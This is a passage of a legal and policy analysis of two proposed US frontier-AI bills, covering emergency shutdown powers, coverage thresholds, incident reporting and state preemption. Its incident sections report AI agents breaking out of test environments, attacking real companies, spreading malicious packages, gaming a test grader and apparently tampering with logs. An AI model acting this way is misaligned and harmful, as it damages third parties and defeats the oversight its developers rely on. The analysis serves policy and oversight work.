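The AI Kill Switch Act never mentions the FRONTIER Act, so a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order was void. An order to take a frontier model offline limits its deployment. If Homeland Security issued the order because the model might kill hundreds of people, it acted on the ground that the clause reserves for Commerce, under a law that lacks the required reference to the FRONTIER Act.

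Homeland Security would reply that its secretary has to determine that a covered incident has occurred but doesn't have to find any risk of a catastrophe, so an order based only on the incident would fall outside the clause. The department could add that courts try to read two statutes so that both have effect, and that Congress would be unlikely to create a shutdown power and disable it in a companion bill.

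This reply works well for minor incidents but badly for serious ones. A shutdown order has to be proportionate, so the department would need to explain why a full shutdown was necessary. The natural explanation, that the model could do enormous harm, would also be the company's best evidence that the clause applied. Homeland Security could therefore have secure authority to suspend a model that had hidden a trivial action, but doubtful authority to suspend one that was about to disable a power grid.

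The order in which the bills passed would also matter. One Congress can't bind a later one, and courts have not required newer statutes to use wording prescribed by older ones. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed second, a court could treat it as an exception to the clause despite the missing reference. If the FRONTIER Act passed second, the company's argument would be much stronger, because the ban on relying on any "other provision of law" would be the newer law. If both passed in one package, a court would probably look for a compromise, such as leaving catastrophes to Commerce and lesser incidents to Homeland Security.

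The exclusivity clause would give companies a serious argument against the most urgent shutdown orders, though it probably would not prevent shutdown orders altogether. Companies could also choose between courts, since the AI Kill Switch Act sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit and the exclusivity clause sends them to the district court.

### Another export order

It is also uncertain whether the clause would prevent a repeat of the June action against Anthropic. A license requirement restricts deployment, and export law is an "other provision of law" that doesn't refer to section 8. There was some evidence that officials feared a catastrophe. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The FRONTIER Act lists helping to develop a cyber weapon as one of the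 ways a catastrophe could occur.

But Commerce's letter gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that the restrictions rested on national security concerns. National security covers far more than imminent catastrophe. A foreign spy agency could gain an advantage from a model that was never likely to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. If Commerce sent the same letter again, it could truthfully say that it had made no finding under section 8 and didn't need one.

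A developer would then have to prove that the stated reason was incomplete. The government did not publish the June letter, as Just Security noted at the time, so the developer might have to rely on officials' interviews and social media posts. Courts are reluctant to question a national security explanation. The clause would still help the developer, because the FRONTIER Act would provide an express right to sue, while the 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute on court review of agencies.

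As written, the clause would bar another export order only if officials admitted, or a court found, that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial reason for it. Officials who claim that a model is about to cause a disaster must follow section 8, with its deadlines, hearing and duty to rescind. This gives them an incentive to claim a vaguer and smaller danger instead, because they can then still try export law, which has none of these limits.

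### Reconciling the bills

One sentence in the AI Kill Switch Act could remove the conflict between the two emergency powers by providing that Homeland Security may issue shutdown orders "notwithstanding section 8 of the FRONTIER Act". This would supply the express reference. Adding a matching exception to the exclusivity clause would be safer.

That would give two secretaries power over the same model. Commerce might lift its order after the developer fixed the problem, while Homeland Security's order continued indefinitely. Congress could avoid this by applying section 8's time limits and rescission rules to both kinds of order and sending all challenges to one court. It could also let Homeland Security act first after an incident and have that department's order end when Commerce issued one for the same model.

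Preventing a repeat of June's events would require a different change. The exclusivity clause would have to cover any restriction based on what a model can do, whatever danger the official cites. It would also need an exception for ordinary export controls on model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the "cleanest fit" for export law. But the government could then no longer act against serious dangers that fall short of a catastrophe, unless Congress also lowered section 8's threshold.

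## Which companies and incidents each bill would reach

The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies based mainly on what they earn from a powerful system, while coverage under the FRONTIER Act depends first on what they have trained. Many companies meet both tests, but some meet only one.

### Four invented companies

Alder sells access to its own model. Birch publishes its model's weights. Cedar sells contract-drafting software built on Alder's model. Dogwood sells an older model and keeps its strongest one for its staff, who use it to write code and design the next model.

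| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train its strongest model | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | None (uses Alder's) | 8 × 10^26 |
| Computing power at market prices | $550 million | $280 million | None (uses Alder's) | $1.1 billion |
| Revenue last year | $6 billion | $15 million | $900 million | $2.5 billion |
| Revenue over 36 months | $12 billion | $40 million | $2 billion | $6 billion |
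| AI development spending over 36 months | $20 billion | $3 billion | $200 million | $14 billion |

Both bills clearly cover Alder. It runs its own model, sells access through a programming interface and earns twelve times the AI Kill Switch Act's minimum. Under that act, it must keep the four shutdown abilities, report covered incidents within 15 days and obey shutdown orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, it is a very large frontier developer, so it has every duty in the bill, from release reports to assessments by an independent verification organization (IVO).

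Suppose, though, that Alder released its strongest model in November and earned only $200 million from it by the end of the year. Alder would probably still have to be able to shut that model down. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and it defines a covered technology only by the computing power that went into it. On that reading, the revenue test determines which companies have duties, and those duties apply to every system the company has that meets the computing-power test. If the revenue test instead applies to each model separately, Alder still qualifies through its older models but might not have to be able to shut down the new one.

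Birch is far below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue minimum. It might also fail the requirement to offer its model through an interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", because users download their own copy. A cloud company that ran Birch's model for customers and earned $600 million from it would meet the tests, even if it had not trained any models itself.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Birch is in the lowest tier. It must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. Its $3 billion in spending would put it in the middle tier if it had more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months. The Act applies that test on the first day of every month, so one large contract could move Birch up. It would then generally have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

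The scope of Birch's duty to report incidents is harder to define. Birch would have to report a catastrophe caused by a downloaded copy, because the duty covers any incident involving "a frontier model of such developer", wherever the model runs. But if a stranger's copy escaped the stranger's control without causing a catastrophe, Birch could argue that it hadn't lost control of the copy because it never had control of it.

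The AI Kill Switch Act probably covers Cedar, even though Cedar has never trained a frontier model, because it operates a system that incorporates Alder's model and gives customers access to the model through a hosted service. Cedar could argue that it sells contract drafts and that only part of its revenue comes from the model. If the same software earned $450 million a year before Cedar added AI, only the other $450 million of its current revenue would count under this argument, which is below the bill's minimum. The bill doesn't explain how to divide the revenue.

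Cedar could meet most of its duties by cutting its connection to Alder's model and suspending its own customers' accounts. But after a shutdown order, a company must preserve the model's weights, which only Alder has. Read literally, the bill would let the department fine Cedar up to $20 million a day for failing to preserve weights it never had. Alder and Cedar would also each have to report the same incident within 15 days of learning of it.

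The FRONTIER Act imposes no duties on Cedar as long as Cedar only uses Alder's model. Fine-tuning the model could change that, because the bill adds the computing power used in fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If Cedar spent $50,000 training Alder's model further on legal documents, the total for the resulting model would exceed 10^26 operations, nearly all of them performed by Alder. The Commerce Department could then treat Cedar as a frontier developer in the lowest tier. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", which suggests counting only the operations that a company performs itself. But that reading would also exempt a company that took Birch's weights and spent a few million dollars removing the model's safeguards.

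Dogwood meets the AI Kill Switch Act's tests through its older model, which cost $400 million in computing power and brings in all of the company's revenue. If the duties apply to every covered technology a company has, Dogwood must also be able to shut down its in-house model. Dogwood would argue that the bill is about systems on the market, and that requiring a company to be able to cut off users' access makes little sense for a model without customers. A laboratory that sold nothing would have no duties under the bill, whatever it ran in its own data centers.

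The FRONTIER Act covers internal use directly. Because Dogwood is a very large frontier developer, it must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and assess the risks of that use in its quarterly summaries. Its IVO must also examine those risks, and Commerce could suspend the internal use. Dogwood would not have to publish a release report on the in-house model, even if it let an outside firm test the model, because the bill doesn't count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment.

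### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was in much the same position as Dogwood. It sold some models, but an unreleased prototype did most of the damage. The prototype could still count as a covered technology of a covered company under the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast notes that the prototype was unreleased and describes the bill's covered systems as those offered to third parties, but that requirement is in the definition of a covered company and isn't repeated in the definition of a covered technology. OpenAI's technical report also describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sold and that took part in the break-in.

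The agents' conduct resembles a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI wrote that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and nobody at the company intended them to fool the test's scoring system. They also got around network restrictions without permission. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass the test it had given them and only their methods were unintended. The clause on concealment might also apply, because Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, reported that agents had tried to tamper with logs. However, a program that grades a test may not count as a monitoring mechanism.

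The larger obstacle is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats this condition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym the whole time.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. OpenAI had meant its environment to be controlled, but on July 8 agents began exploiting a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to reach the internet. The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming at that point. That argument would not be enough to avoid the exclusion, which also covers "other structured testing". The bill neither defines that term nor limits it to controlled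 environments, so it can still cover a test whose agents have escaped their environment.

The department has a better argument in the word "outside". The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face was not being tested, so those acts arguably happened outside the test, even though the agents were still working on it. The purpose of the exclusion supports this reading. Companies might test less if they had to report every misbehavior they deliberately provoked, but avoiding that problem doesn't require excusing an attack on a third party. OpenAI would answer that the bill excludes whatever a model does during a test, no matter who is harmed. The literal wording slightly favors OpenAI, and Congress could settle the point by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

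The bill might have required OpenAI to report two milder events in May even if it didn't require reporting the break-in. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to break through the package server to reach files it needed for a task, and another that used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file it needed. Both events happened during training rather than testing, so the exclusion might not apply.

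The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for testing. Its exception for evaluations applies only to deception, as the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also indicates. The reports also cover internal use, so the model doesn't have to be on sale. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in if it was a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The company would struggle to argue that it had controlled the agents, since they were inside another company's systems from July 11 to 13 and it didn't find out until a week later.

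The 72-hour deadline is less certain, because it depends on when OpenAI knew enough to suspect a loss of control. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, which would make the report due on July 23. But on July 5 its staff had found an administrator-level compromise of the package server and revoked the agents' credentials. If OpenAI knew enough then, the report would have been due on July 8, the day the agents began their next escape. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day rule, the report would be due on July 20 if counted from July 5, or August 4 if counted from July 20. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

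### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, officials were worried about what the models could do. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had done what they asked. None of the AI Kill Switch Act's four kinds of incident fits the officials' concern well, because Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors, or caused deaths or large losses.

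Homeland Security would have had little basis for an order. It would have had to argue that the model pursued a goal its developer did not intend, and Anthropic didn't intend Fable 5 to help people get around its safeguards. But the definition refers to the "developer or operator", and if the Amazon researchers were operators, the model pursued their goal. If they were deliberately probing the safeguards, their work was probably also structured testing.

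The FRONTIER Act's emergency power suits a dangerous capability better, because Commerce can act before any harm occurs. Commerce would have had to find that the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk, most likely by helping someone develop a cyber weapon. The bill counts only assistance that is "not publicly available". Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which would have helped its case. Commerce could have pointed to a separate exclusion for public information, which applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". That wording suggests that Congress didn't want a capability excused because another model also has it. Even so, one narrow jailbreak would have been weak evidence of a possible catastrophe, unless Commerce also had unpublished evidence.

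### The test intrusions that Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

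All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it recognized that the company was real and continued. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
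- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed the code within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.
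- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

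If that finding is right, these incidents fit the AI Kill Switch Act less well than the Hugging Face break-in does. A loss-of-control scenario requires an unintended goal, and the models were pursuing the goal Anthropic had set. Attacking real companies was a method of getting the flag, not a separate goal, though the department could argue that nobody intended those attacks. The models also didn't clearly disobey an instruction, because the prompts didn't limit where they could look for the flag. Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests damage near $100 million.

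Anthropic's tests probably never took place in a "controlled environment", because its models had an open connection from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment. But they were still structured tests, so to overcome the testing exclusion, Homeland Security would again have to argue that attacks on real companies fell outside the testing. It would also have to win the argument about goals.

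Whether the incidents were reportable under the FRONTIER Act again depends on what "loss of control" means. Anthropic could argue that its models carried out their assigned task, but against the wrong targets because of a setup error. The counterargument is that the attacks went unnoticed for months and nobody was in a position to stop them. If the first three cases were reportable, the 72-hour deadline would have been July 27, because Anthropic identified them on July 24. Anthropic notified Irregular and started contacting the affected organizations on July 27. The AI Kill Switch Act's deadline would have been August 8.

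Both deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, and neither bill expressly requires companies to search their old records. Anthropic might not have found the intrusions if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. The FRONTIER Act goes a little further, since large developers must explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents, and an auditor must check whether they follow those frameworks.

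Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A test like this may not meet the definition of red-teaming, but it would still be structured testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic might have had to report the incident even though the institute was running the model, because the reporting duty falls on the model's developer.

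### What the sponsors promised

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers much less than the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu claimed when announcing it. The office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the June restrictions and the break-in, as well as future cases in which a deployed model goes rogue or has "insufficient guardrails". Weak guardrails are not a covered incident, so Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act in June. Its power to act on the break-in would have depended on a disputed reading of the testing exclusion. The duty to keep a working off switch would have changed little, because Anthropic turned its models off within hours and OpenAI's main failure was not noticing what its agents were doing.

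The timing partly explains the mismatch. The posted draft predates the public disclosure of the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). But the sponsors introduced the bill with the exclusion still in it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that the attack had occurred "during an internal evaluation". Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that "unauthorized hacks of other companies" made the bill urgent, according to an article posted by his office (2026). The hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by then had all begun in tests. The department could not remove the exclusion by rule.

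The results below assume that the models in the real cases exceed both bills' computing thresholds.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: sells access to its own model | All duties | All duties |
| Birch: publishes weights, earns little | No duties | Release and incident reports |
| Cedar: builds on Alder's model | Probably all duties, though it can't preserve the weights | No duties, unless fine-tuning counts as training a frontier model |
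| Dogwood: keeps its strongest model in-house | All duties for the older model, arguably for the in-house one too | All duties, but no release report for the in-house model |
| June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably no covered incident | No incident report; emergency order only if Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Doubtful because of the testing exclusion | Probably reportable as a loss of control |
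| Anthropic's four test intrusions | Probably no covered incident | Unclear whether they were a loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Doubtful because of the testing exclusion | Unclear whether it was a loss of control |

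## Support, criticism and the dispute over state laws

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act objected mostly to the power it would give federal officials, while the main objection to the FRONTIER Act was that it would take power from the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned against the June draft, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act and asked for significant changes to the FRONTIER Act.

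The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, according to Politico, had faulted the June draft. But the two bills' sponsors also cooperated. Lieu, Moran, Obernolte and Trahan all sponsored another July bill, on how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about the risks of frontier models, according to Lau and colleagues.

### The case for a kill switch

Lieu made his fullest argument in an August 14 op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (2026). He writes that if he sends his son out with $4 to buy milk and the price has risen to $5, his son will come home without milk rather than rob a bank, but an AI agent lacks that common sense. Lieu finds the break-in at Hugging Face more frightening because OpenAI's agents had no malice and were only trying to pass a test.

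Lieu also argues that in June the government had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that the whole world noticed. He compares the power in his bill to regulators' existing power to recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

The comparison with product recalls supports having a shutdown power, but companies usually get more protection in a recall. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally has to offer a hearing before it orders a recall, and in an emergency it has to ask a judge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department could order a shutdown before hearing the company's objections. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so a future administration could still improvise, as the administration did in June.

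Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Beall predicted that developers who can shut down their agents will release products sooner and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the switch, so his argument supports having a switch more than it supports letting the government order its use.

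Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can stop one that slips out of control. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, said the government needs to be able to shut systems down "when they threaten national security". He considered the bill only a step toward dealing with the risk of human extinction. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, ARI's Chris MacKenzie described the bill more accurately than Leahy did, saying it would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident.

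### The 86 percent poll

Lieu's office also cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute asked people whether they agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Six percent disagreed and 9 percent were not sure. Agreement was 88 percent among Democrats, 86 percent among independents and 83 percent among Republicans. It was lowest among voters under 35, at 74 percent.

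The statement did not specify how the switch would work or who could use it. The poll is therefore evidence of support for requiring companies to have a switch, but only weak evidence of support for giving the Department of Homeland Security power over it. The survey also ended a day before the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models, so respondents answered without that government-ordered shutdown in mind.

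The form of the question probably raised the figure, since people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them. The institute asked most of its policy questions differently, as a choice between two options, each paired with the strongest objection to it. On the five such questions about federal oversight, 62 to 78 percent of respondents chose the stricter option.

The pollster also seems to have ties to one of the bill's endorsers. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Beall calls a January survey by the institute "our polling". Even if these issues inflated support considerably, a clear majority in both parties would still favor some kind of off switch.

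### Fears of arbitrary power

In *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Ibrahim (2026) objected that the bill would give the government "sweeping power" over AI systems and seriously harm competition and security. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that the government could shut AI down "on a whim". The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

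The phrase "on a whim" is an exaggeration, since the secretary would need a covered incident and the company could go to court on the first day. But an official looking for an incident could probably find one. The fear of misuse is strongest for companies that have quarreled with the administration, as Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

The most detailed criticism is an op-ed, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device from the National Security Agency with built-in access for the government, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The op-ed argues that a mandatory kill switch would likewise be a weak point for attackers to exploit. It also makes three objections to the bill's design:

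- **Discretion.** The op-ed argues that CISA would have too much freedom to decide what counts as a risk. This is only partly right, because the department could not redefine an incident.
- **Thresholds.** Revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. The revenue test is the weaker of the two, since it would exempt a company that gives away a powerful model.
- **Testing.** The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which probably leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face.

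The op-ed also predicts that foreign governments won't want to run American agents if the developers have to keep a remote off switch. The June shutdown had already locked out allied countries, so the worry predates the bill. The bill wouldn't require the secretary to consult the State Department or consider foreign users, and its name alone could confirm their fears, though Lieu could argue that a published procedure is less alarming than an improvised one. According to Politico, Reuters reported the day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

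The op-ed recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead of a kill switch. It recommends introducing them after CAISI finishes its security standards for AI agents. These measures might prevent some incidents, but none would help officials stop one that had already begun.

### What the FRONTIER Act would close to the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states and local governments from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

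- **Transparency:** what a developer must disclose about catastrophic risks, including its safety plans and test results.
- **Outside checks:** audits, certification and other third-party assessment of how a developer handles catastrophic risks.
- **Incident reporting:** what a developer must report to a government about safety or security incidents and about events that could lead to catastrophic harm.

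The bill would preserve four kinds of state law. States could keep general laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence law. They could regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, through laws such as those on consumer protection or civil rights, as long as they imposed no duties on developers about building or releasing models. They could pass laws to protect minors from harm by AI systems, and they could set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

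The ban applies only to the three listed subjects, so a law on any other subject doesn't have to fit one of these four categories to survive. A state could still require developers to be able to shut their models down, as California's SB 1047 would have done, since that is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident.

| State rule | Likely result under section 9 |
|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a frontier AI framework | Barred |
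| Illinois's yearly audits | Barred |
| New York's 72-hour incident reports | Barred |
| California's protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Survives |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Survives, except for disclosures about catastrophic risk |
| A duty to be able to shut a model down | Survives |

The word "new" makes the first three results less certain. California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes no new obligations and that the ban applies only to later laws. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but a court would give the bill's text more weight than a sponsor's summary. If the sponsors want to displace the existing laws, they should delete "new".

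In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute also found that 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But the 50 percent group might accept preemption once a federal law exists, which is what the FRONTIER Act offers. The institute didn't ask whether a federal law should displace state rules before its own requirements take effect.

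### The objections of Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, raised that timing issue. Section 9 has no start date, so it would override state laws on enactment, long before any independent verification organizations (IVOs) were operating.

But no state requires the kind of assessment an IVO would make, so states would lose no equivalent while the market developed. The gap is in frameworks and incident reports. If the bill had become law on October 1, 2026, California could have stopped receiving incident reports that day, while the Commerce Department would have had until March 30, 2027 to open its own reporting channel. Large developers would have had until October 2027 to publish a federal framework. There would have been no gap in audits, because the federal requirement would have begun about three months before the Illinois one.

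Congress could close the gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked for this in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Carson also objected that the ban on state laws, unlike the one in the June draft, never expires. Congress could repeal it, but a repeal would need the same broad support as any other bill.

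The sponsors defend a national standard in general terms. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan says the bill gives developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", and Scott Peters contrasts it with "a fifty-state patchwork". The patchwork is small so far because the three state frontier laws are so similar, but it could grow. These arguments justify having one standard, but not ending state duties before the federal ones begin.

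ARI's third objection is that loose drafting could extend the ban to state laws that protect patients and consumers from ordinary harm. The clauses on transparency and audits are fairly safe from this problem because they apply only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. States could probably even require safety plans from the developer of a dangerous model below the computing threshold.

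The clause on incident reporting is much broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum level of harm, and the bill's definition of an AI developer has no size requirement. Read literally, section 9 would bar a state from requiring companies that train diagnostic models to report wrong diagnoses to its health department. The state could put that duty on hospitals or on all makers of medical devices, but not on AI developers in particular. Under the exception for minors, a state could make a chatbot's developer report a conversation that led a 17-year-old to self-harm, but perhaps not the same conversation with an 18-year-old. Limiting the clause to catastrophic risks, as the other two clauses are, would solve the problem.

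Carson's last objection to the bill's design was that AI companies would do their own cost-benefit analysis when deciding whether to release a high-risk model. This is only partly true. At a very large developer, the IVO does the analysis, but its conclusion doesn't bind the company. At smaller developers, nobody is required to do one. The company therefore still decides whether to release the model unless the Commerce Department issues an emergency order, a power for which Carson gave the sponsors credit.

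### Bullock's critique of the June draft

In *Congress Should Do Something* (June 2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. But he thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced too many state laws.

Bullock argues for a federal law partly because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents and audits that state laws require. California's law lets a company comply with a vague document, and he cites xAI's brief, general framework as an example. Illinois's law requires audits but gives no agency express power to write detailed rules for them. Companies pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding. He also argues that the federal government should start early, because it will eventually have to handle serious AI risks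 and can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

The draft's weakness was the phrase "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state rule for companies that offer chatbots could count as regulating development if the companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace many state laws on chatbots and children. He was more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became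 more dangerous.

He proposed that states give up only the rules that the federal law replaced. The July text comes close to that.

| Bullock's objection to the June draft | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| It displaces too many existing state laws | Largely met: the ban covers three subjects and exempts laws protecting minors |
| It blocks future state laws as risks grow | Partly met: the ban covers fewer subjects but never expires |
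| It protects only whistleblowers who report a violation of law | Not met: the bill has no whistleblower section |
| Developers may not have to act on an assessor's findings | Partly met: Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency, but developers still don't have to make the recommended corrections |

ARI also criticized the lack of whistleblower protection. Bullock's reasoning implies that dropping the draft's section matters less than it seems to, because state laws, including California's, already protected the reports it covered. He wanted protection for employees who disclose a serious danger even when their company has broken no law, as in a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

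The July bill authorizes no money, so it is weaker on federal capacity, which was Bullock's main reason for wanting a federal law. He nevertheless called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it to be hard to pass. Trahan's office chose which endorsements to publish, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Even so, Bullock, AVERI and the advocacy group Encode AI all said the bill still had problems.

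### The White House and the AI companies

The White House took no reported position on either bill in July. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), a Reuters article, cites an official who said only that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation after the break-in. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the administration's general view that heavy restrictions could make American AI companies less competitive.

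The administration was also working on alternatives that didn't need Congress. Lau and colleagues report that by late July the administration had sent the leading developers a draft of voluntary safety and security standards for new models. It was also considering an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers. Such a regulator would be closer to the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors than to a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act offers the White House less on state laws than it requested in March, when the administration wanted to keep states from regulating AI development at all.

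Neither pair of sponsors listed an AI developer among its supporters. The July coverage by Politico, Reuters and Lau and colleagues reports no position on either bill from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for slowing AI development, but the letter did not endorse either bill. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter about a different issue, access to models with published weights. The trade group NetChoice raised concerns about trade secrets in June, but it was commenting on the earlier draft.

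Anthropic had supported successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois law. OpenAI had preferred what it called "reverse federalism", in which states adopt a common baseline. The FRONTIER Act would make OpenAI's approach federal law on three subjects. It would also substitute federal audits for the state audits that Anthropic had supported.

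## What legal advisers told companies

Most companies that use AI would have no duties under either bill, but a shutdown order against a supplier could still stop their work. Lawyers and consultants therefore wrote much of their advice in the summer of 2026 for buyers of AI. Few advisers compared the two bills directly. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, summarizes both, but in separate entries among dozens of others.

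Some of the advice was out of date or soon became so. Mintz's *AI* (2026), the law firm's August 7 Washington report for businesses, described the June discussion draft as stalled and did not mention that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June 9 alert for companies that develop or use AI, gave the draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports, which the sponsors cut to 72 hours in July. A developer relying on DLA Piper's June summary would plan to hire one licensed assessor for both audits and assessments, but the July bill assigns the audits to a separate auditor.

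### Advice for developers

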